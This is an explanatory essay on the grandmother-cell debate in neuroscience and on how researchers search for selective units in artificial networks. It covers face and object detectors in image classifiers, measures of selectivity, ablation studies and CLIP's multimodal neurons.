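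The term "grandmother cell" comes from a story the neuroscientist Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in about 1969. A fictional surgeon finds about 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother and removes them all from a patient's brain. The patient still understands what a mother is, and he remembers the blintzes he ate on Thursdays, but not who cooked them. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

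In 1972 Horace Barlow published a "neuron doctrine" for perception, which held that a small number of active cells, each carrying a lot of information, represent what a person sees. He thought one cell could not capture every aspect of a percept, so he proposed several "cardinal" cells in place of the single "pontifical" cell that William James had imagined in 1890. He used the term because there are more cardinals than popes.

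### Three claims under one name

The phrase "grandmother cell" covers at least three claims. The first is that only one neuron represents Jennifer Aniston. The second is that a neuron responds only to Aniston, though thousands of other neurons may do the same. The third is that an observer can interpret a cell's firing without knowing what the rest of the population is doing. Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, treats this stand-alone "meaning and interpretation" as the defining property of a localist unit.

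One of these claims could be true of a brain even if the others are false. In Lettvin's story, each cell responds to only one thing, but 18,000 cells respond to each thing. A neuron that fires for both Aniston and Lisa Kudrow responds to more than one thing, but someone who sees it fire can still guess that one of the two actresses is on the screen.

### The odds of finding the Aniston cell

Simple arithmetic rules out one cell per thing. The 2005 testing sessions yielded about 47 recorded units each, and the patients saw about 90 pictures. The medial temporal lobe has roughly a billion neurons. Suppose each picture showed a different thing, and each thing had exactly one cell. The expected number of matches in a session would be

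47 × 90 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000004

If each thing had only one cell, researchers would need about 240,000 sessions to expect a single match. Each thing would need about 240,000 cells to produce an average of one match per session. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found 132 responsive units in 21 sessions. So if researchers find an Aniston cell at all, there are almost certainly a great many of them.

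The case against one thing per cell is weaker. The 2005 researchers doubted that each cell responds to only one thing for three reasons: some units responded to more than one person or object, the sessions covered only a tiny part of all possible stimuli, and the researchers had quickly found pictures that triggered responses. On the third point, if a patient knows 10,000 things and every neuron is devoted to one of them, a session should produce 47 × 90 / 10,000 ≈ 0.4 matches, or about nine over 21 sessions. The actual count was about 15 times higher, but it was inflated because the testing sessions included things that had already triggered a response in screening.

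In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006), Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues estimated sparseness, *a*, which they defined as the fraction of stimuli to which a neuron responds. If a person's brain represents *U* things, a cell devoted to one of them has *a* = 1/*U*, while in a fully distributed code *a* is about 1/2. They first treated every value of *a* as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update on data from 1,425 units recorded in 34 sessions. They estimated that *a* was between 0.2% and 1%, with a mean of 0.54% under their stricter criterion for a response.

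A rough check gives a similar figure. The average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, or 3,696 unit-picture pairs. On average, 16.4 pictures activated at least one unit, and 16.4 / 3,696 is about 0.44%.

At 0.54%, about 5 million of a billion neurons respond to a typical thing. If an adult recognises 10,000 to 30,000 things, each neuron responds to between 50 and 150 of them. That would refute the idea that each cell responds to only one thing, but Waydo and colleagues regard 0.54% as an upper bound. Electrodes miss neurons that stay silent throughout a session, and familiar pictures probably draw more responses than unfamiliar ones.

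Whether concepts must share neurons depends on how many neurons each concept uses. In *Scientific American*'s "A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept" (2013), Quian Quiroga, Fried and Koch put the number at no more than about a million and suggest that it could be 10 or 100 times smaller, perhaps close to Lettvin's 18,000. They also estimate that a typical person remembers at most 10,000 concepts. At 18,000 neurons each, 10,000 concepts would need 180 million neurons, less than a fifth of those available, so each concept could have its own.

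The assumption that all the recorded neurons have the same sparseness is also a problem. With a = 0.54%, the model of Waydo and colleagues predicts 15.9 responsive units in a typical session, each responding to about 1.3 pictures. They found 7.9 responsive units, so each must have responded to at least two pictures on average. They call the overall agreement very good, but one would expect this mismatch if a few neurons responded broadly and the rest hardly ever responded.

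Collins and Jin reanalysed the 2005 data in *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain* (2007), allowing for more than one population of cells. They estimated that fewer than about 5% of the cells belong to a broadly responding population. The rest could be selective enough to distinguish 100,000 or more categories. That figure depends on how many silent neurons the electrodes missed, possibly 30 for every one recorded, and on the assumption that those neurons would respond to the right stimulus, though some may have a different function.

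### Bowers and his critics

The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers made the best-known case for taking grandmother cells seriously. His paper *On the biological plausibility of grandmother cells* (2009) challenged parallel distributed processing (PDP), a school of neural network modelling that became popular in the 1980s. He understood PDP to require distributed codes, and argued that recordings from single neurons are compatible with localist models.

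His argument depends on the difference between what a cell responds to and what it codes for. One model of reading has a unit for each word. The letters of "blur" activate the "blur" unit strongly and the "blue" unit slightly, because the words share most of their letters. The "blue" unit still stands only for "blue". By the same reasoning, a neuron that fires strongly to Oprah Winfrey and weakly to Whoopi Goldberg could still be an Oprah Winfrey cell.

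In *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), Plaut and McClelland object that Bowers never defines "codes for". McClelland had helped build both PDP and the reading model. They point out that the standard definition concerns activity and applies only relative to a chosen set of things. The model's unit for an initial "t" is localist for letters but part of a distributed code for words, since many words begin with that letter.

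They suspect that Bowers is talking about where a network stores its knowledge. Deleting the "time" unit stops the model from treating "time" as a word, because that knowledge was in the unit's connections. But electrodes record activity, and the same activity can arise whether the knowledge is concentrated in one unit or spread across many.

Plaut and McClelland also question the evidence from recordings. In a 1992 experiment on monkeys, only one of 850 neurons responded strongly to one of 27 faces, and it responded weakly to another. A localist would say that the other 849 neurons represent faces the experimenters did not show, but the selective neuron might have responded to some of those faces too. Bowers had suggested that the 50 to 150 stimuli in Waydo and colleagues' estimate might all be views of one person. Plaut and McClelland answer that the estimate refers to distinct things.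 If each neuron responded to only one, a sparseness of 0.2% or more would mean that a person can recognise at most 500 things.

The objection they consider most serious is about what counts as one thing. They imagine a slice of toast that Bowers ate on 28 February 2009. He could not already have had a cell for that slice, since he had never seen it before. If he has a cell for toast in general, that cell cannot distinguish buttered from unbuttered toast, and however a localist defines the categories, some single cell's category will include things that differ in ways that matter. If every slice leaves behind its own cell, he recognises the next slice through many of these cells together, and the code is no longer localist.

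Bowers replied in the same exchange that the theory covers only familiar categories, and he quotes the reply in a later blog post, *The persistent and unreasonable confusion regarding grandmother cells*. Bowers argues that McClelland needs a cell for one tulip on his table only if he can tell it apart from other tulips. Otherwise a general tulip cell is enough, and he identifies the flower when that cell fires above a threshold. The particular look of each tulip could come from the combination of neurons active at all levels of the visual system.

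This answers the objection that a brain would run out of cells. It also narrows the disagreement. Both sides now accept that a pattern over many neurons represents the details of a particular tulip or slice of toast, but they still disagree about whether a dedicated cell also represents the familiar category. Max Coltheart, who is sympathetic to localist models, commented under the post that one's grandmother isn't a category, and that a true grandmother cell must respond to one specific individual.

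Quian Quiroga and Kreiman (2010), in *Measuring sparseness in the brain*, argue that grandmother-cell, localist and distributed codes lie on a continuum and are hard to tell apart in real data, so researchers should measure sparseness instead of applying these labels. They also expect distributed codes in early sensory areas and sparser ones in higher areas. Sparseness is easier to measure than what a cell "codes for", but it does not answer Bowers's question. Noisy recordings would barely distinguish a localist code with 1% of its elements active at a time from a distributed code with 2% active.

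### Different verdicts on the same cell

Localists expect a cell to respond weakly to things other than the one it stands for, though their critics often treat such responses as evidence for a distributed code. Page (2017), in *Localist models are compatible with information measures*, calls a model localist if every familiar thing has at least one unit that responds most strongly to it. A cell for Page's great-aunt would respond somewhat to his grandmother, who looked like her, but hardly at all to the wrestler Giant Haystacks. The great-aunt cell therefore carries information about which of the other two is present, although it stands for neither.

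Page disputed the conclusion of a 1996 study of 14 face-selective neurons in monkeys. The researchers had found that the number of faces they could tell apart from the neurons' responses grew exponentially with the number of neurons, and they concluded that the code was distributed. Page simulated a localist network on 110 photographs of faces and reproduced the pattern. But if both kinds of code predict the same recordings, those recordings can't support a localist code either.

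The same problem affects *Distributed Temporal Coding of Visual Memory Categories in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (2025). Its models used the activity of 721 neurons from 24 patients to predict which of five categories a picture belonged to. The researchers called the code distributed because contributions to the predictions were spread widely across the neurons. But a neuron can help to predict a category without being part of the brain's own code for it. *Neuronal allocation and sparse coding of episodic memories in the human hippocampus* (2025) reports a statistical sign of sparse coding for items that raised a neuron's firing when first viewed and that the patient later remembered. A sparse code can still be distributed, so this finding doesn't settle the dispute.

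Suppose a neuron fires strongly to Aniston and about half as strongly to Kudrow. By their own definitions, the parties would classify it differently:

| Who | What they ask about the cell | Is it a grandmother cell or localist? |
|---|---|---|
| Bowers | Does firing above a threshold identify one familiar category? | Yes, if Kudrow stays below the threshold |
| Page | Does it respond most to one familiar thing, and does every familiar thing have such a cell? | Yes, if the rest of the system is like this |
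| Plaut and McClelland | Does one element stand for each thing, or a pattern over many? | One cell's responses cannot show this |
| Quian Quiroga and Kreiman | What share of stimuli does it respond to? | The label adds little; the cell is sparse |
| Roy | Does its firing have a meaning on its own? | Yes |

These differences can make an experiment irrelevant to the theory it is meant to test. In 2017 Chang and Tsao reported that neurons in a monkey's face-processing cortex respond to single dimensions of a 50-dimensional description of faces, and that about 200 of them together identify a face. They concluded that single cells do not encode individual faces. Bowers objected that the monkeys had never met the people in the photographs, and that no theory predicts grandmother cells for strangers. Bowers, Martin and Gale make the same objection more generally in *Researchers Keep Rejecting Grandmother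 Cells after Running the Wrong Experiments*. The objection to Chang and Tsao's conclusion is fair, but an experiment that could not have found grandmother cells is not evidence that they exist.

### Why the idea survives

In *The Value of Failure in Science* (2019), the philosopher Ann-Sophie Barwich treats the grandmother cell as a failed idea and asks why it has lasted. Part of her answer is that the idea tied together three lines of research that were going well in the 1960s: neurons are selective, similar neurons cluster in particular regions, and signals converge through a hierarchy. The idea was also too vague for any single result to refute, because researchers did not agree on whether the cell responded only to sight, or whether it stood for one grandmother or for grandmothers in general. And for a time there was little to replace it. Hubel and Wiesel wrote in 1979 that they doubted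 such a cell existed but had no good alternative to offer.

Barwich thinks sparse coding now provides that alternative, and that concept cells belong with it. The idea of grandmother cells came from a hierarchical model that builds complex responses from simple ones, whereas concept cells seem to depend on learned associations. She also cites an experiment in which patients saw an ambiguous blend of Bill Clinton's and George Bush's faces. The neurons' firing matched the face the patient reported seeing, which a simple bottom-up account would not predict.

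Roy (2020), in a commentary on *The Value of Failure in Science*, replies that grandmother cells and concept cells have the same definition. Researchers describe concept cells as selective, abstract, meaningful and invariant across the senses, and Gross wrote that grandmother cells were originally conceived as multimodal too. A cell that combines a face with a voice must have learned an association, so associative learning can't distinguish the two kinds of cell. Roy concludes that any argument against grandmother cells is also an argument against concept cells.

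Roy is right that Barwich's distinction concerns how the responses arise more than what the cells are. But the list of shared properties leaves out exclusivity, meaning that a cell responds to only one thing, and Quian Quiroga and his co-authors doubt that property. Concept cells and grandmother cells are the same if the test is whether an observer can interpret a single cell on its own, but not if the test is exclusivity.

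Roy also argues that a cell with a meaning of its own cannot, by definition, belong to a population code, but a cell can have both properties. If one cell fires for Aniston and Kudrow and another for Aniston and Brad Pitt, each response is interpretable, but only the two together identify Aniston. Roy's figure of 40% for the share of abstract cells in the medial temporal lobe can also mislead. In the 2005 data, 39% of the responsive units passed the invariance test, but those that passed were only 5% of all the units recorded.

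### What would settle each claim

The claim that the brain has only one cell for each thing is wrong if two neurons in the same brain respond to the same thing. Waydo and colleagues found that 4.1% of pictures activated at least two recorded units in the same session. Together with the sampling arithmetic, this finding makes the claim almost certainly false.

No experiment can prove that a cell responds to only one thing, because there will always be things that nobody showed the patient. A longer experiment could still test the estimate that each neuron responds to 50 to 150 things, or about 0.5% of everything a person recognises. If that estimate is right, a neuron has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰) of responding to at least one of 600 more things chosen at random. Showing each of the 600 six times for one second would take an hour. If most concept cells responded to none of them, the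 estimate would be far too high. The researchers would have to decide beforehand what counts as one thing, since otherwise a defender of grandmother cells could always say that a cell for Aniston and Kudrow is a cell for the blonde women in *Friends*.

Bowers's version is about recognising familiar things, which H.M. could still do after his surgery, so concept cells are the wrong cells to test it on. A better experiment would record from the visual cortex of monkeys while they look at animals they know, then silence every cell that responds strongly to one of those animals. If a third of the cells took part in representing each animal, this would also remove about a third of the cells for every other animal, and the monkey should get worse at recognising all of them. If the code were localist, the monkey should lose only the ability to recognise that one animal. However, the experiment may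 not be able to distinguish a localist code from a distributed code with a sparseness of 0.5%, because silencing one animal's cells would then remove only about 0.5% of the cells for any other, assuming that the overlaps are random.

Whether an observer can interpret one cell's firing without recording others depends on how many other things set the cell off outside the experiment. If the Aniston neuron responded to 50 of the things the patient knew, and the patient encountered all of them equally often, only one burst of firing in 50 would be due to Aniston, despite the neuron's perfect score in the test. To measure the actual proportion, researchers would have to record the neuron during days of ordinary conversation, reading and television, and count how often Aniston was involved when it fired.

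## The search for object-detecting units in image classifiers

In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) cited the Aniston recordings and asked whether a network could develop something like a "grandmother neuron" for faces without being told which pictures contained a face. Over the next decade, other researchers reported units for beds, buses and butterflies, and disagreed about how selective such units are and whether networks need them.

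### Face and cat units from unlabelled video

Le and colleagues, from Google and Stanford, trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on single unlabeled frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network learned to reconstruct each frame from its own internal activity while keeping that activity sparse.

The researchers then showed the network 37,000 test images, of which 13,026 were faces. For every unit, they tried 20 thresholds and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best unit classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, with about twice as many errors. The best unit for human bodies scored 76.7% and the best for cat faces 74.8%, in test sets with the same share of positive images.

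Choosing the best of many units and scoring it on the same images inflates its score. But the best unit in a copy of the network with random weights, chosen the same way, reached only 67.0% for faces. The content of the videos also mattered. When the researchers removed every training image in which a face detector found a face, the best unit's score dropped to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best of 100,000 simple filters.

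The face unit also kept responding when the researchers shifted, resized or rotated ten test faces. Unlike a convolutional network, this network did not apply the same weights everywhere in the image, so the unit's tolerance of shifts was less predictable from the network's design. The unit responded to faces in general, so it resembled the face cells in monkeys' visual cortex more than it resembled the Aniston neuron. Nobody tested it on one person's face, drawing and name.

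### Objects that nobody labelled

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014), Zhou, Khosla and colleagues studied a convolutional network that sorted photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The network's training labels named the scenes but not the objects in them.

For each unit, the researchers found the 60 images, out of 200,000, that activated it most. They covered small patches of each image and measured how much the activation changed to find the parts the response depended on. Online workers then saw the 60 images with only those parts visible, named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit. The unit's precision is the share of images that fit. If 50 of the 60 images showed lamps, for example, the unit would be a lamp detector with a precision of 83%. About 60% of the units in each layer passed the researchers' threshold of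 75%, though many of those responded to colours or textures.

In the last convolutional layer, 141 of the 256 units seemed to detect objects. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to different types of lamp. The network had mostly learned to detect objects that help distinguish scenes. The number of units for an object correlated more strongly with the number of scene types for which that object was the best clue (0.84) than with how often the object appeared (0.54). When the researchers reduced bedroom pictures to the minimum the network needed to recognize the scene, the bed remained in 87% of them.

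Precision is measured on only the top 60 images, or 0.03% of the set. A lamp detector with 100% precision could still fail to respond to most lamps.

### How to score a unit's selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, used a measure that takes in every image. They adapted it from neuroscience, and later authors call it class-conditional mean activity selectivity. A class here is one of the categories the network learns to tell apart. If *a* is the unit's mean response to its preferred class and *b* its mean response to all the others, then

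selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

The result is 0 if the unit responds equally to every class and 1 if it responds to only one. Values in between can be misleading. Suppose a test set has ten classes of 100 images each, and one class is butterflies. A unit outputs 10 for ten of the butterflies and for ten of the other 900 images, and 0 for the rest. Then a = 1 and b = 1/9, and the score is (8/9) / (10/9) = 0.8. Yet the unit output 0 for 90% of the butterflies, and half the images that activated it showed something else.

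The score can also be too low. A unit that outputs 0.9 for every butterfly and 0.8 for everything else separates the two perfectly, but its score is 0.1 / 1.7, or about 0.06.

Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells, worked with Ella Gale and others to compare such measures on the same units. They ran AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept only the 721,536 images that it classified correctly. They published the comparison in *Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units* (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019) and *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020).

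One hidden unit responded strongly to monarch butterflies, and its scores depend heavily on the measure:

| Measure | What it asks | Result for the butterfly unit |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | What share of the 60 most activating images belongs to one class? | 98% |
| Class-conditional mean activity selectivity | How far does the mean response to one class exceed the mean response to the rest? | 0.92 |
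| Localist selectivity | Does every image of the class activate the unit more than every other image? | No |
| Top-class selectivity | What share of the class activates the unit more than any image from outside it? | Under 5% |
| Maximum informedness | At the best threshold, what is the share of the class above it minus the share of other images above it? | 0.82 |

Of the 60 images that produced the unit's strongest responses, 59 showed monarchs, but the test set contained 1,241 monarch images. The unit's output was zero for 72 of these, which were ordinary, recognisable pictures.

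### What the AlexNet comparison found

None of the hidden units that Gale and colleagues tested was localist. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of 2,239 units had a class-conditional score above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. A high class-conditional score also did not identify a single preferred class. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

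The most selective units also had many false alarms. The unit with the highest informedness, 0.91, responded to monarchs too, and Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold were not monarchs. These two figures are slightly inconsistent. An informedness of 0.91 means that at most 9% of the 720,295 non-monarch images can exceed the threshold, so false alarms could make up at most about 98% of the images above it.

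The 98% figure is high mainly because monarchs are rare in the test set, at about one image in 580. With equal numbers of monarchs and other images, the same threshold would classify about 95% correctly. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in a scene classifier as an aeroplane detector, and that unit was right 85.6% of the time on a similarly balanced test. The two groups disagree more about what a unit must do to count as a detector than about how units behave. Gale and her co-authors acknowledge that this is partly a matter of terminology.

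Localist selectivity and top-class selectivity are extremely strict measures for a set of 720,000 images, since one unusual image can ruin a unit's score. AlexNet's output units, for example, are each trained to signal one class, but Gale and colleagues found that a typical one had a top-class selectivity of only about 5%. The figure rose to about 80% after the network's final step, which turns the outputs into probabilities. The Aniston neuron had a perfect score against 80 other pictures, but nobody knows how it would have scored against 720,000.

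The researchers also tested activation maximisation, which generates artificial images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. They made 100 images for each of 3,299 units and asked people whether each set had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the viewers said yes for 4.3% of units in the last convolutional layer, 3.1% in the next layer and 59.3% in the output layer. Viewers had to say no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so the other hidden units may still have responded to something a person could name. Interpretable images were also a poor guide to selectivity. For example, everyone saw dogs in the images for one convolutional unit, but that unit's mean response was highest for the class "monitor".

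ImageNet's classes are narrow, so the top images of a unit that detects dogs in general would be divided among many breeds, and its precision for any one class would be low. To allow for this, the 2020 paper also examined the units that an automated method had rated as the best bus detectors in three other networks, counting school buses, minibuses and trolleybuses as one class. None of these units reached 75% precision, and one had no buses among its top images.

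### Networks that hold several words at once

Bowers had already found localist units in a different kind of network, the recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself and so can keep information over time. In 2014 he and his colleagues trained recurrent networks to remember words. The University of Bristol's *Why do some neurons respond so selectively to words, objects and faces?* (2014) explains that networks learned a distributed code when they had to store one word at a time, but developed units that responded to only one word when they had to store several at once.

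Bowers and his co-authors explain the difference by what they call the superposition catastrophe. Suppose four units represent four words, with RACHEL switching on units 1 and 2, MONICA units 3 and 4, JOEY units 1 and 3, and ROSS units 2 and 4. This code works well for one word at a time. But RACHEL and MONICA together switch on all four units, and so do JOEY and ROSS, so the network can't tell which pair it is holding. If each word has a unit to itself, any combination is clear. (The superposition of features in interpretability research is a different idea.)

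The catastrophe depends on how much the patterns overlap. If each word used ten units chosen at random from 1,000, three words together would switch on about 30. The chance that another word's ten units all fall among those 30 is less than one in a trillion, so a sparse distributed code could also keep several words apart. Holding many things at once favours selective units but doesn't require one unit per word.

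*Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (2015), from the same group, describes recurrent networks that had to recall words that were new to them. The networks that succeeded had learned localist codes, which is evidence against the standard objection that such codes handle new things badly. Some of their units stood for single letters, which may help because a new word is a new arrangement of familiar letters.

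AlexNet processes one image at a time, so its lack of localist units fits Bowers's explanation. But Gale and colleagues point out that the recurrent networks were also much smaller, and there is evidence that networks can learn localist units without holding several things at once. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained small networks to sort strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes. These networks handled one string at a time, yet up to about 10% of their hidden units were localist. Such units became more common when the researchers randomly switched off most of the hidden layer during training, and rare when the network had one output unit for each class. AlexNet also has one output unit for each class, which might explain its lack of localist units just as well as the superposition catastrophe does.

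### Removing selective units

A selective unit is not necessarily important to the network. Morcos and colleagues tested this by ablating one unit at a time. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the damage was almost unrelated to the unit's selectivity (a correlation of 0.095). In a network that sorted small images into ten classes, removing selective units did less damage than removing unselective ones (−0.428), mainly because of the early layers. In a larger ImageNet network, selectivity made no difference. They warned that studying highly selective units to understand a network may be misleading, but they measured selectivity only for classes, not for other features such as objects within a scene.

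These experiments measured accuracy averaged over all classes. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured accuracy for each class separately. They removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Removing a unit for waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class by 50 points.

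More than half the units in that layer caused a drop of over 10 points in at least one class when removed. Taking the worst of 365 classes exaggerates the effect, because some classes will do badly by chance. But chance should also produce large gains, and the gains were slight. Selectivity had failed to predict overall damage, but it did predict damage to the worst-affected class, so both groups' results can be right. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) similarly reports that some units are important to most classes, some to a few and some to none.

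Other units can also cover for a missing one, so Bau and colleagues removed units in groups. Their scene classifier had 512 units in its last convolutional layer. The four that mattered most for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The researchers tested how well the network could tell ski resorts from other scenes, where guessing would score 50%:

| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
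|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units lowered accuracy over all the scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The pattern was similar for the other classes. This experiment resembles the cell-silencing one that would test Bowers's theory in monkeys, and its result doesn't favour a localist code for scenes. Several units together represent a ski resort, and the units for snow or trees also help with other scenes.

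Bau and colleagues also switched units on and off in a network that generates pictures. Switching off 20 tree units in a network that generates pictures of churches removed more than half of the tree area and left the buildings intact. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but not to the sky.

### Training against selectivity

Ablation removes a unit from a network that has learned to rely on it, so it can't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) tested this by penalising or rewarding the units' average class selectivity during training, in addition to penalising errors.

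In one network, penalizing class selectivity cut its average from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. In another, the penalty reduced selectivity by a factor of about 20 and accuracy by only about two percentage points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy in every network tested, to about 25% in the first network when the reward was strong. The researchers concluded that networks don't need class-selective units to classify images well, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a "red herring".

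The penalty used the same formula that the butterfly example showed to be unreliable. Training could lower the score by adding a constant to a unit's output, which loses no information, or by moving the selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos checked for both. A second measure of selectivity also fell, as did the selectivity of the best combination of units they could find. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the selectivity of the best combination hardly changed. Other researchers had found most of the object detectors in those layers, so the penalised networks may have represented similar information there in a more distributed form. The experiment also measured selectivity for the classes a network must name, which can differ from selectivity for objects. A bed unit that helps to recognise both bedrooms and youth hostels has lower class selectivity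 than a unit for bedrooms alone, even if it responds only to beds.

*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity is important for learning during the first few passes through the training data. Selective units could therefore help a network learn even if the finished network does not need them.

Neuroscientists have long assumed that a cell that responds strongly to something matters for processing it. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that studies of artificial networks have undermined this assumption. Her warning applies to concept cells, since a person might remember Jennifer Aniston well without the neuron that fires for her. The ablation results suggest how to test this. Researchers who silenced a patient's Aniston cells would have to ask about Aniston in particular,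 because a general memory test could miss the loss, just as overall accuracy hid the damage to the classifier's recognition of bedrooms and youth hostels.

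## CLIP's multimodal units compared with concept cells

The bed and butterfly units in image classifiers responded to photographs, but nothing in those networks' training connected a picture of a thing with its written name. In March 2021, Goh, Olah and colleagues at OpenAI reported units that respond to both pictures and written names in CLIP, an image-and-text model. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, compares one of these units with the Halle Berry neuron. The two are alike in the range of pictures and words that activate them. They differ much more in how they come to respond and in what the response is for.

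### How CLIP learns to match pictures with captions

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and the other does the same for a caption. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images and captions from the internet. As Bu and Gandelsman (2025) explain in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, training raises the cosine similarity between an image's vector u and the vector v of its own caption:

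sim = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The similarity is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

The two networks could reach a similarity of 1 by giving every image and every caption the same vector. To prevent this, the training also compares each image with the captions of other images. Suppose a photograph of Spider-Man has a similarity of 0.3 with its own caption and 0.1 with each of two others. CLIP multiplies these numbers by a scaling factor, which might be 20, to get 6, 2 and 2. It then converts them into probabilities, and the right caption gets e⁶ / (e⁶ + 2e²), or about 96%. Training pushes this probability towards 100%. It does the same for the probability of matching each caption to the right image.

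A film still, a comic panel and a book cover with only a title may all have captions that mention Spider-Man. The caption network gives those captions similar vectors, so the image network has to give the three images similar vectors too, although their pixels have almost nothing in common. A unit in a late layer that is active for all three images can reduce the error on each.

The training also rewards CLIP for reading a word even if it doesn't connect the word to the thing it names. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) traces CLIP's reading ability to captions that repeat the words printed in the picture. About half of the training images contain text, and most of those have such a caption, according to the summary in *Reading Between the Layers* (Karki, Vázquez and Kementchjedhieva, 2026). For these images, the network can find the right caption by transcribing the letters.

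Karki and colleagues tested whether CLIP does more than transcribe printed words. They trained a simple classifier on one layer's activity for photographs of 143 kinds of object, then tested it on images of the objects' printed names, and vice versa. Photographs became recognisable from about 40% of the way through the network and printed words from about 60%. Classifiers trained on photographs worked on printed words, and vice versa, only in roughly the last tenth of the network. They also compared each photograph with its correct name and with a word one letter away, such as "horse" and "house". In the deepest layers, the photographs matched the correct word more closely.

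Two networks of similar size, trained on images without captions, recognised both photographs and words but hardly linked them. Captions therefore seem to matter a great deal, though a much larger network trained on more images showed some transfer without them.

The training objective explains why CLIP links pictures to names somewhere in the network, but not why a single unit would encode that link. The training error depends only on the final vector, so the link could be spread across many units. Sheridan Feucht, writing for Bau Lab, finds it surprising that some of these features are localised to one unit, and the Halle Berry analogy "a little bit weird". Contrastive training may not be essential for producing such units, since Goh and colleagues saw similar ones in an earlier version of the model that learned to generate captions word by word.

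### The last convolutional layer

Goh and colleagues examined the last convolutional layer of the image network in four CLIP models. They focused on a mid-sized one, RN50-x4, which has about 2,560 units in that layer. For each unit, they looked at the images that activated it most and at the English words that activated it most when printed as images.

They also used feature visualisation, another name for activation maximisation, in which a program changes an image step by step to raise a unit's activation. For a unit that responds to faces, logos and words, the result is often a jumble or shows only one of them, so they steered the image towards a chosen theme. They first trained a simple classifier to separate, say, faces from other pictures, using the activity of an early layer. The program then changed the image to raise both the unit's activation and the classifier's score for faces.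 The resulting picture shows which kind of face activates the unit, but it can't show that the unit responds more strongly to faces than to other things, because the researchers chose the theme.

Unit 244, the main example, responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic drawings, spider-themed icons and the printed word "spider". Goh and colleagues contrast it with a unit from an older classifier that responds to photographed faces but not significantly to drawn faces or text.

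Unit 244 also responds to real spiders, which share little with the superhero except a name and an emblem. The Halle Berry neuron, by contrast, distinguished the actress from her Catwoman costume. Unit 244 may be more like the neuron that fired to both aeroplanes and the star of *Airplane!*, because in both cases a word connects two very different things.

To estimate how many units are this easy to describe, the researchers checked a sample of 50. They judged 76% interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%) and 18% polysemantic but with recognisable parts, and they could make no sense of the remaining 6%. These were their own judgements, and a unit could count as interpretable without responding to both pictures and words. Some units responded to people, others to emotions, religions, art styles, brands or holidays, and about 4% to regions of the world.

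### The Trump unit and its neighbours

A unit's top-ranked images are a poor guide to the rest of its activity, as the monarch butterfly unit in AlexNet showed. Goh and colleagues therefore studied a unit for Donald Trump across its whole range, from the most negative activation to the most positive. They divided the range into equal bands, sampled images from each band, about 650 in all, and sorted them by hand into categories without seeing the activations. Of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% related to Trump. Researchers have no comparable figure for a concept cell.

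But the 90% applies only to the strongest activations, which are rare. If moderate activations were 1,000 times as common as those above 30 standard deviations, and a tenth of the moderately activating images related to Trump, about nine in ten of all the images that activated the unit would be unrelated to Trump. Strong and moderate activations did differ in another unit, which responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Flags and country names produced its strongest activations, while the moderate ones mostly depended on the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

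The Trump unit responds more weakly to people associated with him than to Trump himself. The researchers collected photographs of public figures speaking at a microphone, to keep the setting roughly the same. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump, activated the unit less than he did, and its activation was well below zero for photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. A unit for Barack Obama likewise responds weakly to Michelle Obama. The researchers found no unit for Jennifer Aniston, but they found one for *Friends* that responds to her.

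Most of the people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own. Instead, combinations of units represent them. For instance, the Trump unit helps to represent Pence. Trump was the only person for whom the researchers found a unit in every CLIP model, and the other people with units varied from model to model.

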